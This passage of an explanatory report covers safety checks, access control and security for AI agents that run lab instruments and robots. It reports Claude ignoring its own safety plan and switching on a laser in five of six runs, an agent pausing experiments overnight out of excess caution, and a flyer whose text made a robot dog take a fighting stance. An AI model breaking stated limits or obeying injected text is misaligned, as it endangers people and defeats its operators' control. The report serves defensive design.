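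QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used the standard on a laser that has to hold its frequency to about one part in a trillion. A vibration or a blocked beam can knock the laser off its frequency, and it may then settle on a wrong one while appearing stable. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the correct frequency. The company's own recovery script took about 150 seconds and worked 58% of the time, noze reports.

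Claude rewrote the script overnight in a loop. One instance proposed an improvement, a second coded it, a third ran it on the laser, and a fourth read the log and decided what to change. The finished script recovered the laser without human help in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%), taking 14 seconds or less. All five failures came from one condition of the test equipment, and the script correctly reported each one. It also caught all 43 spontaneous frequency jumps during the pilot, although the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% with only 43 cases.

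No AI model takes part when the script runs, so the 99.3% measures a program that engineers can read line by line. The agent developed the script by trial and error, which was practical because a failed attempt takes only a few seconds of laser time. In a second project, QuEra let the agent try about 12,500 settings of the laser's feedback controls and reversed every one that made the laser lose its frequency. A chemist can't reverse an overheated reaction, so the success doesn't carry over to reactors.

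At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude ran a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. It recovered by itself from failures to pick up pipette tips, and it found pipetting speeds that the company's experts considered reasonable. But protein solutions foam, and the bubbles distort the volumes and the final reading. Claude treated the errors as a software fault and tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more foam. Staff had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run.

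No limit would have stopped those retries, because each was a routine transfer of a normal volume. At Tetsuwan Scientific, another pilot user, the system responded better to bubbles in a tube. After a camera detected them, the system looked for a suitable device in the laboratory and messaged the staff to ask whether to spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. A picture of bubbles may be easier to interpret than an error code.

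### Who checks a limit that is wrong?

Suppose a user means to limit a sample heater to 37 °C but types 73. The driver will reliably enforce the 73 °C limit, and the sample will overheat. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a step in which a second person confirms the numbers. The same gap exists if an agent writes the tags after an interview, and the user may not read them at all.

Such mistakes are easy to make. A chemist setting up RABIT, the safety tool from British Columbia, spent about three hours entering the equipment's details and another four correcting them with the developers' help. One of the errors was a position entered as negative that should have been positive.

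People quickly notice a limit that is too low because it blocks normal work, but a limit that is too high has no visible effect until it is needed. The mistakes that remain in a laboratory's settings are therefore mostly limits that are too high, which are the dangerous kind.

Manufacturers can help by building their own limit into the device, as the maker of the Canadian laboratory's hotplate does. If the driver always applies the lower of the manufacturer's limit and the user's, a typing error can't take the device beyond what it was built for. That protects the heater, but not a sample that spoils at 50 °C. The best way to check the limit that protects the sample is to try to exceed it on purpose. Wattoo and colleagues deliberately broke each of their rules, using a simulator and a testbed of cheap robot arms and cardboard instruments, and confirmed that RABIT raised an alarm every time.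 A laboratory could do the same by replacing the sample with a tube of water and sending a command for 38 °C.

An agent that drafts a limit should not be the only one to check it. If the agent has misread the manual, it will probably write the wrong limit and later send a command that the wrong limit allows.

### A gate for trapped-ion experiments

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Duke University and the University of Maryland in which an agent writes its own control code and a separate program controls whether that code can run. The system is for experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms that electric fields hold in a vacuum while lasers cool and measure them. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the routines for cooling the ions and calibrating the lasers, mostly from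 short requests such as "Build a Ramsey fringe measurement."

The agent can communicate only with the gate. Every command needs a token, a digital permit that matches the exact contents of that command. The gate issues most tokens automatically. It first searches the agent's script for forbidden instructions. It then runs the script on a simulated copy of the equipment, records every frequency, voltage and pulse produced, and compares each one with the limits for that device. If any value is outside the limits, the gate blocks the script. If the simulation is inconclusive, the gate holds the script for a person to review.

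People issue the tokens for actions with irreversible effects, such as switching off the field that holds the ions, and for instruments that the simulation doesn't cover. The agent cannot use two pieces of hardware. The gate rejects any script that operates the oxygen valve, and the oven that supplies the atoms is not connected to the agent.

The team tested the gate with 1,932 scripts and ran about 250 tests of its internal workings. The gate rejected every direct attempt to exceed a limit, including attempts that built up a value gradually over many repetitions. It also approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in the set. The gate doesn't use a language model to decide, so the same script and limits always produce the same result. Some scripts that it should have rejected still got through, partly because a text search can't recognise every disguised form of a forbidden instruction.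 The gate's designers meant it to stop an agent that makes mistakes, not a determined attacker.

Its other weaknesses matter even when the agent isn't trying to cause harm. The simulation assumes that every measurement made during a script returns zero, so it follows only one path through the code. A script with 20 yes-or-no decisions has $2^{20}$ paths, or about a million, and simulating them all would take far too long. The team therefore excludes scripts whose actions depend on measurements taken during the run, which rules out many experiments in which an instrument has to react within microseconds.

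The gate also checks only the commands within each script, not how they combine with the state in which an earlier script left a device. In the example of the sealed vessel, a script that closes the vent and a later one that turns on the heater would both pass. Limits on combinations, such as the total power of several channels that feed one laser beam, work only if the operator has thought to set them. Wang and colleagues also hold the operator responsible for wrong or missing limits, but that doesn't help to find the mistake.

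Their paper is inconsistent about devices that the operator forgot to list. According to the description of the gate, it blocks these devices and calls a person, but according to the test summary, it lets them through. A laboratory that copies the design should test this case first.

### Safe-SDL

*Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of dealing with combinations. It starts from the operational design domain, a term from driverless cars for the conditions in which a system may operate, and writes it as a set of permitted states:

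$$C = \{x : c_i(x) \le 0,\ i = 1, \dots, m\}$$

Here $x$ describes the whole laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks of material, and each $c_i$ is one requirement. Because $x$ covers everything, a requirement can involve two devices. For the sealed vessel, let $v$ be 1 when the vent is closed and 0 when it is open. The requirement

$$v\,(T - 90) \le 0$$

then forbids temperatures $T$ above 90 °C while the vent is closed and allows them when it is open.

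*Safe-SDL* also uses control barrier functions, which would slow the heating as a reactor approaches its maximum temperature, much as they slow a gripper near a vase. They can fail in chemistry because, once the ingredients are in the vessel, the reaction may release heat faster than any cooling system can remove it, and then no command can keep the temperature within the limit. The danger therefore has to be identified before the pump starts.

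The proposal's transaction checks are meant to keep instruments within safe limits. When an agent submits a request, the software records the current state of the devices involved and reserves them, so that another agent can't close a vent in the meantime. It then simulates the whole operation and carries it out only if the result is a permitted state. Afterward, the software uses sensors to confirm that the laboratory is in the expected state, then releases the devices.

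In the paper's main example, an agent asks to add a catalyst all at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the request. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes because the heat is released more slowly. If a reaction releases 90 kilojoules, for example, it gives off an average of 50 watts over 30 minutes but 9,000 watts over 10 seconds. A cooling system that can remove 100 watts can easily handle the slower release but would hardly affect the faster one.

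The idea of a transaction comes from databases, which can undo a half-finished change. A laboratory usually can't undo a step such as adding a catalyst to a mixture. The final confirmation is also only as reliable as the sensor. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that produced both the target and an unwanted by-product with the same mass. The instrument measured mass, so the system recorded a success and continued with the wrong mixture.

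The evidence for the framework comes from other groups' laboratories and benchmarks. *Safe-SDL* lists overheated reactions, robot collisions and mistaken materials among the incidents in such laboratories but gives no rates, so it is unclear how many its checks would prevent. The simulation is the hardest part to get right because predicting a temperature spike requires good data on the reaction, and nobody has such data for many of the reactions that self-driving laboratories study.

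### Five kinds of check

A simpler approach is to tell the model what not to do. In *I gave Claude a laser*, a physicist let Claude Opus 4.5 control a small laser diode and asked it to estimate the current at which the diode starts to emit laser light, without reaching that current. Warnings about eye injuries made no difference. In six runs, Claude first had to write a safety plan. It wrote sensible plans, then broke them. It switched the laser on in five of those runs and avoided doing so in the sixth by accident.

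Only one of the 13 runs truly succeeded. Its prompt gave the likely range of currents, the correct voltage and the light level at which to stop, so the physicist had to know most of the answer in advance. The test was small, and newer models may do better. Still, Claude can ignore a limit written in a prompt, so it would be much more effective to have the power supply enforce that limit.

RABIT checks each command against fixed rules, such as "the arm may not enter a device whose door is closed", before the command runs. A colleague of the developers introduced 16 dangerous errors into working scripts. RABIT caught 8 at first, 12 after the developers had improved it, and 13 with a simulator that tracked the arm's path. The later figures overstate how well RABIT catches new errors, because the developers had already seen these ones. RABIT missed an arm carrying on without its vial, for example,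 because the gripper had no sensor to detect whether it was holding one.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Dangers that nobody listed | Its own departures from a good plan |
| Fixed rules | Known bad combinations of devices | Anything without a rule or a sensor |
| Simulation | The effects of a whole script before it runs | Whatever the simulated laboratory leaves out |
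| Physical interlock | One specific condition, even if all software fails | Wrong actions that are physically permissible |
| A person | Pointless or unforeseen actions | Small omissions, and everything that happens while they sleep |

The checks also differ in speed. RABIT's rules added about 0.03 seconds to a command, while its simulator added about 2 seconds and more than doubled the running time. Interlocks and relief valves add no delay. A relief valve on the sealed vessel would open at a set pressure regardless of the output of the agent, the driver or the simulation. But someone has to install a device for each danger, and no valve can detect that an agent is mixing foam into a sample.

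False alarms matter as much with laboratory instruments as with robots. RABIT raised no false alarms in its tests. Wattoo and colleagues report that another laboratory at the same university had stopped using its safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions.

### Approval for anything outside the protocol

One proposal for closing the remaining gaps is to let an agent do whatever the approved protocol states and require it to ask a person before doing anything else. The rule is easy to understand, and it covers dangers that nobody has listed. But a protocol may permit a harmful action or omit a safer one. If Genentech's protocol had allowed retries after an error, Claude could have gone on making foam without asking, but would have needed permission to move to a clean well.

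At QuEra, according to noze, Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before steps it considered even slightly risky, so some experiments sat paused all night. The team still preferred an overly cautious agent to one that was not cautious enough.

A rough calculation shows the cost. Suppose that staff are away for $T$ hours, that situations outside the protocol arise at random $\lambda$ times an hour, and that the run stops at the first one. The average working time is then

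$$H = \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

If a situation that needs a person arises once every five hours on average, then over 14 hours the laboratory works for an average of 4.7 hours and stands idle for 9.3. If the staff write responses to the common problems into the protocol, so that only one in ten of these situations still needs a person, the average working time rises to 12.2 hours.

Someone on call could answer instead. At the original rate, the agent would wake them almost three times a night, and someone approving a request on a phone at three in the morning may not read it carefully. Waiting can be dangerous too. RABIT stops the experiment when it detects a problem, and its developers warn that this could leave an arm holding a volatile liquid where someone might bump into it. A protocol for overnight work therefore also needs to specify a safe state to pause in, such as with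 the vessel cool, the vent open and the arm empty.

*Safe-SDL* proposes relaxing supervision gradually, typically after hundreds of operations without an incident, and tightening it again if an incident occurs. Three hundred runs without an incident support an incident rate below 1%. That may be good enough for a protein test that costs a few dollars, but a laboratory that heats a pressurised reactor every night could still average up to three or four incidents a year.

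## Who may command a machine, and how is access controlled?

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide who or what may give which commands to a machine. Actuation limits restrict what the machine may do, but not who may command it. A heater limited to 40 °C will still accept a command for 39 °C from anyone whose message reaches its driver, including a visitor on the laboratory's Wi-Fi.

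Access control needs two checks. Authentication establishes who is sending a command, for example by a password or a digital certificate. Authorisation establishes whether that sender may give that command to that machine. A hotel guest's key card may be genuine, but it should open only her own room. Several robot makers have implemented authentication but not authorisation.

The principle of least privilege limits the damage when a check fails. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as restricting users, or processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. This definition covers AI agents, since they are processes that act for users.

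### An identity for the agent

The easiest way to connect an agent to an instrument is to let it log in as the technician who set it up. The agent then has all her permissions, including some it doesn't need, such as ordering chemicals, and the log shows her name beside commands she never saw. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies, recommends logging an AI system under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines.

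The log should also name the person the agent is working for, because her rights matter too. A sensible rule gives the agent only the overlap of three sets of rights:

$$R = R_{\text{person}} \cap R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{task}}$$

If a chemist isn't trained to use the laboratory's laser, an agent working for her can't switch it on, even if the same agent may do so for a physicist who is.

Rights to read and rights to write should be separate. An agent that only monitors a heater needs to read its temperature but not set it. Rights should also be limited to specific devices, since access to "all heaters" would include one that a colleague installs next month for a different purpose. They should expire when the task ends. Otherwise, a forgotten agent, or someone who has stolen its credentials, can still operate the equipment a year later.

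The agent must not be able to alter the record of its commands. The gate or driver that passes on each command should therefore write the entry, before it forwards the command, to a computer on which the agent has no account. To make tampering visible, each entry $m_i$ can get a fingerprint that depends on the one before it,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, m_i)$$

where $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code. Anyone who changes entry 40 has to recompute every later fingerprint, and the last one will then differ from a copy that the laboratory keeps elsewhere.

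Access-control standards for AI agents are still at an early stage. In a NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Their three suggested use cases are office work, computer security and software development, none of which involves controlling physical equipment. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, offers a summary of the comments received and invites more on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Anthropic's announcement of its Model Hardware Standard gives no details of authentication, role-based permissions or audit logs, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026).

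### Permissions for an overnight assay

An assay is a test that measures something in a sample, such as how much protein it contains. Suppose an agent runs one on 96 samples between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., using a liquid handler, a heater and a robot arm that carries plates between them. The chemist responsible has approved a protocol and is on call. A program outside the agent checks every request against a table like this one.

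| Request | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a temperature, a plate position or a camera image | Passes | Changes nothing physical |
| Transfer liquid between wells listed in the protocol | Passes | The chemist approved it |
| Move to a clean well after a failed transfer, up to three times | Passes | The protocol includes this response |
| Set the heater between 20 and 40 °C | Passes | Covers the assay's 37 °C |
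| Carry a plate between the liquid handler and the heater | Passes | Staff have tested this path |
| Heat a plate to 45 °C | One person | Outside the protocol, but within the heater's limit |
| Continue after 8 a.m. | One person | Someone else may need the equipment |
| Raise the heater's limit or the arm's top speed | Two people | Weakens protection for every later run |
| Discard the original samples | Two people | Nobody can reverse it |
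| Move the arm while the enclosure is open | Enabling switch on the machine | Someone may be inside |
| Restart after an emergency stop | Reset button on the machine | Someone has to look first |
| Edit the log or extend its own rights | Always refused | No assay requires it |

The agent can't use a centrifuge in the same room because the table doesn't list one. The table also needs limits on totals, such as the number of transfers. An agent stuck in a loop that repeats a permitted transfer every ten seconds would make 5,040 of them in 14 hours. The assay needs perhaps 300, so a cap of 350 would stop the loop within an hour.

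Approvals have to reach the program through a channel the agent can't write to. If the chemist approves requests by email and the agent can send email from her account, the agent can approve its own requests.

Requiring a second person helps less than it seems to. If each reviewer misses a dangerous change 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. But suppose that the second reviewer trusts the first and signs without reading half the time. The chance that the change gets through is then

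$$0.1 \times (0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1) = 5.5\%$$

Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer would reduce the problem.

A chemist at home can approve a higher temperature from a chart, but she can't tell whether a cleaner's hand is near the robot arm, so some requests depend on switches on the machine. These switches should be wired so that no software can operate them. Then even an agent with stolen passwords, or a chemist fooled by a convincing message, can't start the arm while the enclosure is open.

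### Control networks and office networks

Factories had to guard against stray commands long before they used AI agents. People open attachments from strangers on office computers, so engineers keep those computers away from the network that runs the pumps and ovens. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, describes this separation in terms of zones and conduits. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) explains that a zone is a group of equipment with similar risks and a conduit is the communication between two zones. One part of the standard, published in the United States by ISA (2020), a professional society for automation engineers, requires a plant to divide its system into zones and conduits, then assess the risk and set a target security level for each.

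Automation Inside's *IEC 62443 Without Jargon* gives an example with four zones. The office zone contains email and business software, and the control zone contains the computers that run the machines. A buffer zone holds servers that pass data between these two, and a separate safety zone contains the emergency systems. Security levels run from 1 to 4, and level 2 is meant to withstand deliberate misuse by people with little skill.

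A general-purpose agent is most useful when it can work in several of these zones. A plant manager might want one agent to read suppliers' emails, update the production schedule and set the oven to match. Suppose a supplier emails a correction to the curing temperature, and the new figure is wrong, by mistake or on purpose. The agent reads the email in the office zone and sends an ordinary "set temperature" command in the control zone. The firewall between the zones allows the command because it comes from an authorised agent in the correct format. The agent has become a conduit that isn't on the network plan, and the firewall can't inspect the meaning of the information it carries between zones.

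CISA advises plants to push data out of the control network and give the AI system no standing access back in. This works well for a model that predicts when a bearing will fail, which needs only data. An agent that controls ovens must send commands into the network, so a plant that uses one can't fully follow the advice. CISA recommends limiting such active control unless a person is in the loop. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants.

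One compromise is to use two agents. The office agent reads the email and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as product number, quantity and temperature. A simple program checks each value against the recipe for that product and passes the form to an agent in the control zone, which never receives the email. This keeps persuasive text from reaching the second agent, although a wrong temperature can still get through if it lies within the recipe's range. The drawback is that the second agent can't look anything up. If the oven shows an unfamiliar fault, the agent can't search the internet for the manual.

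### Text on a sign is not an order

Robots also take in text through their cameras, which they need in order to slow down at a "wet floor" sign or read a bottle's label before picking it up. But a language model receives its developer's rules, its user's instruction and any words in the camera image as the same general kind of input. Ma and colleagues point out that nothing strictly isolates the rules from what users or the surroundings supply, so a model can follow instructions on a poster as if they came from the robot's owner.

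A sign fails both of the checks a command should pass. It carries no proof of who wrote it, and posting it doesn't give anyone the right to direct a robot.

The security firm VicOne demonstrated the problem with a robot dog in 2026, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. The firm had trained a VLA to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and take a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer. When researchers put a flyer with words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists. One weakness of the test is that the flyer may also have hidden the picture that prompted the heart. VicOne also sells robot security, and it had trained the dog to box. A robot without that training might have done nothing.

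A workable rule is that text in the surroundings may make a robot more careful but may never give it new permissions. The robot can slow down for a "wet floor" sign or turn back at "staff only", but a "robots may enter" sign doesn't let it in unless it already has permission to enter. A prankster can still delay deliveries with a false warning, but that is much less harmful than a false permission would be if robots obeyed it.

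A model can mistake the text on a sign or label for an order, so the model can't be the only safeguard against following it. A separate permission check limits the damage. If a label tells the laboratory's agent to heat a plate to 90 °C and that exceeds the agent's permitted temperature, the check rejects the agent's request. A request for 39 °C, within the limit, would be allowed and might still spoil the samples.

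A visitor to a warehouse can talk to a humanoid robot as easily as its supervisor can, so the robot should accept tasks only from registered staff. Anyone should be able to stop it by pressing the button on its body, without a password. A stop command sent over the network should require authentication, because someone at a distance can't see whether the robot is halfway down a flight of stairs, where stopping could make it fall.

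### Who can refuse or withdraw a model?

When a model runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives every request. It can refuse a request, look for signs of misuse across a conversation, and close an account, much as a cloud laboratory can turn away a customer. The provider loses most of these powers when the model runs on the robot, and nearly all of them with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

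| | Cloud model | Closed model on the robot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider refuse a request? | Yes, case by case | Only through training or built-in software | Only through training, which a user may undo |
| Can it withdraw access? | Yes, at once | Perhaps, when the robot next connects | No |
| Can it correct a fault? | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, if the robot receives updates | Only by publishing a new version |
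| Does the robot work without a network? | No | Yes | Yes |

The Physical AI Safety Institute thinks developers can prevent harmful use in large part because they host models remotely. It expects robotics to move away from remote hosting because of delays and lost connections, and warns that users could remove an on-board model's safeguards by training it further.

CISA suggests that operators of power stations and waterworks ask suppliers whether a product can run on site without constant access to the internet or the supplier's cloud. It also suggests giving operators control over when AI features are switched off. It warns that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's orders, even against the customer's interests.

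The two positions differ because they address different threats. A company elsewhere that can refuse commands is a useful safeguard when a robot's owner wants to hurt somebody. But the remote connection is the weak point if the threat is an outsider breaking into a waterworks or a supplier coming under pressure. A household robot and a water pump can therefore reasonably have different access arrangements.

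A robot that doesn't need a network can also work in a mine or a basement, and pictures of the owner's home or product designs can stay inside the building. Withdrawing a cloud model in the middle of a task can cause harm. For example, a provider that suspends a lab's account overnight because of a billing error would leave an assay half finished, so the machines must be able to reach their safe state without a model.

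A closed on-board model could have a licence that the robot must renew every 30 days. The provider could refuse to renew the licence for a stolen or misused robot, which would disable its model within 30 days, while honest owners could still use their robots offline for weeks. But someone with full control of the robot's computer might be able to disable the licence check, and the provider could not disable a model already copied elsewhere.

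### Updating a whole fleet

If a robot's maker can install new software on it at any time, the maker can make it do anything, so the right to update the software outranks every right in the assay's permission table. Feng and colleagues place update pipelines in the cloud layer of an AI-controlled robot, along with the shared models and data that connect a fleet.

Robots should install an update only if it has a valid digital signature, which shows that the holder of the maker's secret key approved those exact files. This authenticates the update but doesn't establish that it works well or that the owner wants it installed now. A factory that has measured its robots' contact forces has reason to delay a new vision-language-action (VLA) model, because the robots may move differently afterwards. But a delayed update may also contain a security fix, so makers could help by releasing security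 fixes separately from new models.

Makers can also release an update in stages. Suppose a faulty update causes one dangerous movement per 1,000 hours of operation, and the maker needs 24 hours to notice and withdraw it. For a fleet of 10,000 robots that run continuously, the expected number of dangerous movements is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 24}{1{,}000} = 240$$

If the maker starts with 100 robots, the number falls to 2.4.

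This precaution misses rare faults. If a fault causes one dangerous movement per 100,000 hours of operation, the first 100 robots would probably show nothing on the first day, and the full fleet would then average 2.4 dangerous movements a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the maker would have to run the 100 robots for about 3,000 hours, or 125 days. That delay may be acceptable for a model that slightly improves towel folding, but it is far too long to leave the other 9,900 robots with a published security flaw.

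### Security flaws in commercial robots

Unitree, whose cheap humanoids and robot dogs many laboratories use, has had the most publicity for such flaws. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two of its robot dog models and two of its humanoid models in September 2025. The flaw gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and say the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes. It also said its robots work offline by default and promised to manage permissions better, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*.

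Unitree handled the next case much better. In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the company's small humanoid. One attack depended on a Unitree cloud service that checked whether a user had a valid account, but not whether that account owned the robot (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree added the missing check in July, before Laflamme published. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree also paid Laflamme $5,000 and that he called the cooperation close to ideal. Flaws inside the robot take longer to fix than flaws in a cloud service. Unitree released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme has not tested it (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026).

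Laflamme showed the attack spreading between only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse. He also warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). That risk is another reason to run protective functions on a separate computer.

Other makers have had similar security problems. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes an engineer who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller and found he could control about 6,700 of the vacuums.

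| Product | What was wrong | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum cleaner | The server gave one user access to other people's machines | Updates in early 2026, with some concerns remaining, and a $30,000 reward |
| Shark vacuum cleaners | One machine's credentials could command others | Fixed in the cloud in July 2026 |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use | The control page needed no login on the robot's own Wi-Fi | No fix reported by early December 2026 |
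| LeRobot, open-source robot software | Accepted network input without authentication | Fix written, but not in a stable release by June 2026 |

The entries for Shark and Ghost Robotics come from Modern Robotics & A.I., and the one for LeRobot comes from Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026). LeRobot's technical lead acknowledged that the project had in the past put research ahead of security. Because Shark's flaw was in the cloud, owners didn't have to install a fix, but a cloud flaw can also expose many machines at once. The researcher who found it saw about 674,000 vacuum cleaners in one region that appeared to have the command feature, although he took control only of machines he had bought.

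In December 2026, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that of 255 flaws specific to robots, 167 (65.5%) let someone attack over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. These figures cover only flaws that researchers have looked for and published. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. An expensive robot with no published flaws may therefore have had less scrutiny.

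New flaws keep appearing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a critical flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog, published on 24 October and rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, with no known attacks at the time. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. If that network has no internet access, the robot can't download its maker's fixes, so somebody has to install them by hand.

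## Do automated laboratories make biological or chemical weapons easier to build?

The fear is that an automated laboratory could do the practical work of making a biological or chemical weapon for somebody who lacks the skill to do it by hand. A customer with a genuine account and permission to use every instrument in a cloud laboratory could still intend to make something harmful, and access control wouldn't reveal that.

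### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into written instructions. A biologist, for example, learns from experience to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts this expertise among the main historical safeguards against catastrophic misuse of science, because it is difficult to acquire outside a professional laboratory.

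SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, thinks people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a safeguard. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together easy skills and very hard ones. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. Many people have the easy skills; American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

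Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, is more reassured, because a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of finishing is below 1%. But this allows only one attempt at each step. With three attempts at each, it becomes

$$\left(1 - 0.5^3\right)^7 = 0.875^7 \approx 39\%$$

Extra attempts help only if the person can tell that a step has failed and roughly why, and that judgement takes years to learn. Manual skill is therefore probably a weak barrier, and most of the disagreement should be about judgement.

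### The case for worrying about automation

A liquid handler measures tiny volumes, so its user doesn't have to practise doing it by hand. Once a procedure has worked, the machine can run it again unchanged. A cloud laboratory's customer can "just copy and paste" an experiment, according to an advocate quoted in Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science*.

An AI model might supply some of the judgement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates current models as up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. AI models and robots can also work together. In a test described in *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a model now more than a year and a half old, wrote a protocol that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA, a routine job in biotechnology.

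In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that cloud laboratories could let people secretly develop weapons components, though it still considered access to a laboratory a hurdle, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Since then, AI agents have run long experiments in automated laboratories with little help. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which reviews work on AI in biology, notes that none of that work shows anyone making a weapon from start to finish.

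Much of the tacit knowledge in an automated laboratory belongs to its staff. Ginkgo's staff, for example, had to find out why GPT-5's recipes gave such scattered results. A customer benefits from this expertise without having it, which supports the worry that automated laboratories make weapons easier to build. But the experienced people who handle the customer's experiment may wonder what it is for.

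### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI models can replace tacit knowledge comes from an eight-week trial that Active Site, an American non-profit, ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

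Working with a harmless virus, the participants attempted five tasks that represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only training was safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. They had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves, and could try each task as often as they liked.

Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models seemed to help with growing cells (68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without), but that difference could also be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further before failing. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of AI may therefore have been anything from reducing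 the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

AI helped much less in the trial than most experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results. Their median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also said in advance that they would put this chance at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 5% without AI and 25% with it.

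### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

The models' poor results in the trial were puzzling because they had done so well on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models used, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Possible explanations are that hands-on skill is a barrier and that the models of 2025 gave bad advice.

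Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. According to the notebooks, of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials, 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The original count had 56 of the 60 requesting the right materials, which made poor manual technique look like the main reason so few finished.

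As a rough estimate, a perfect robot could have raised the number of successes from 12 to 29 at most, because it would still have carried out the 31 bad plans. Perfect advice without a robot would have raised it to about 25, if the people with bad plans had otherwise succeeded at the same 41% rate. The two together could have raised it to 60. The 41% may be too high, since people who chose the right materials were perhaps more careful in general. Even so, the estimate suggests that automation matters most when the model's advice is already good.

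That advice has improved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the trial's participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

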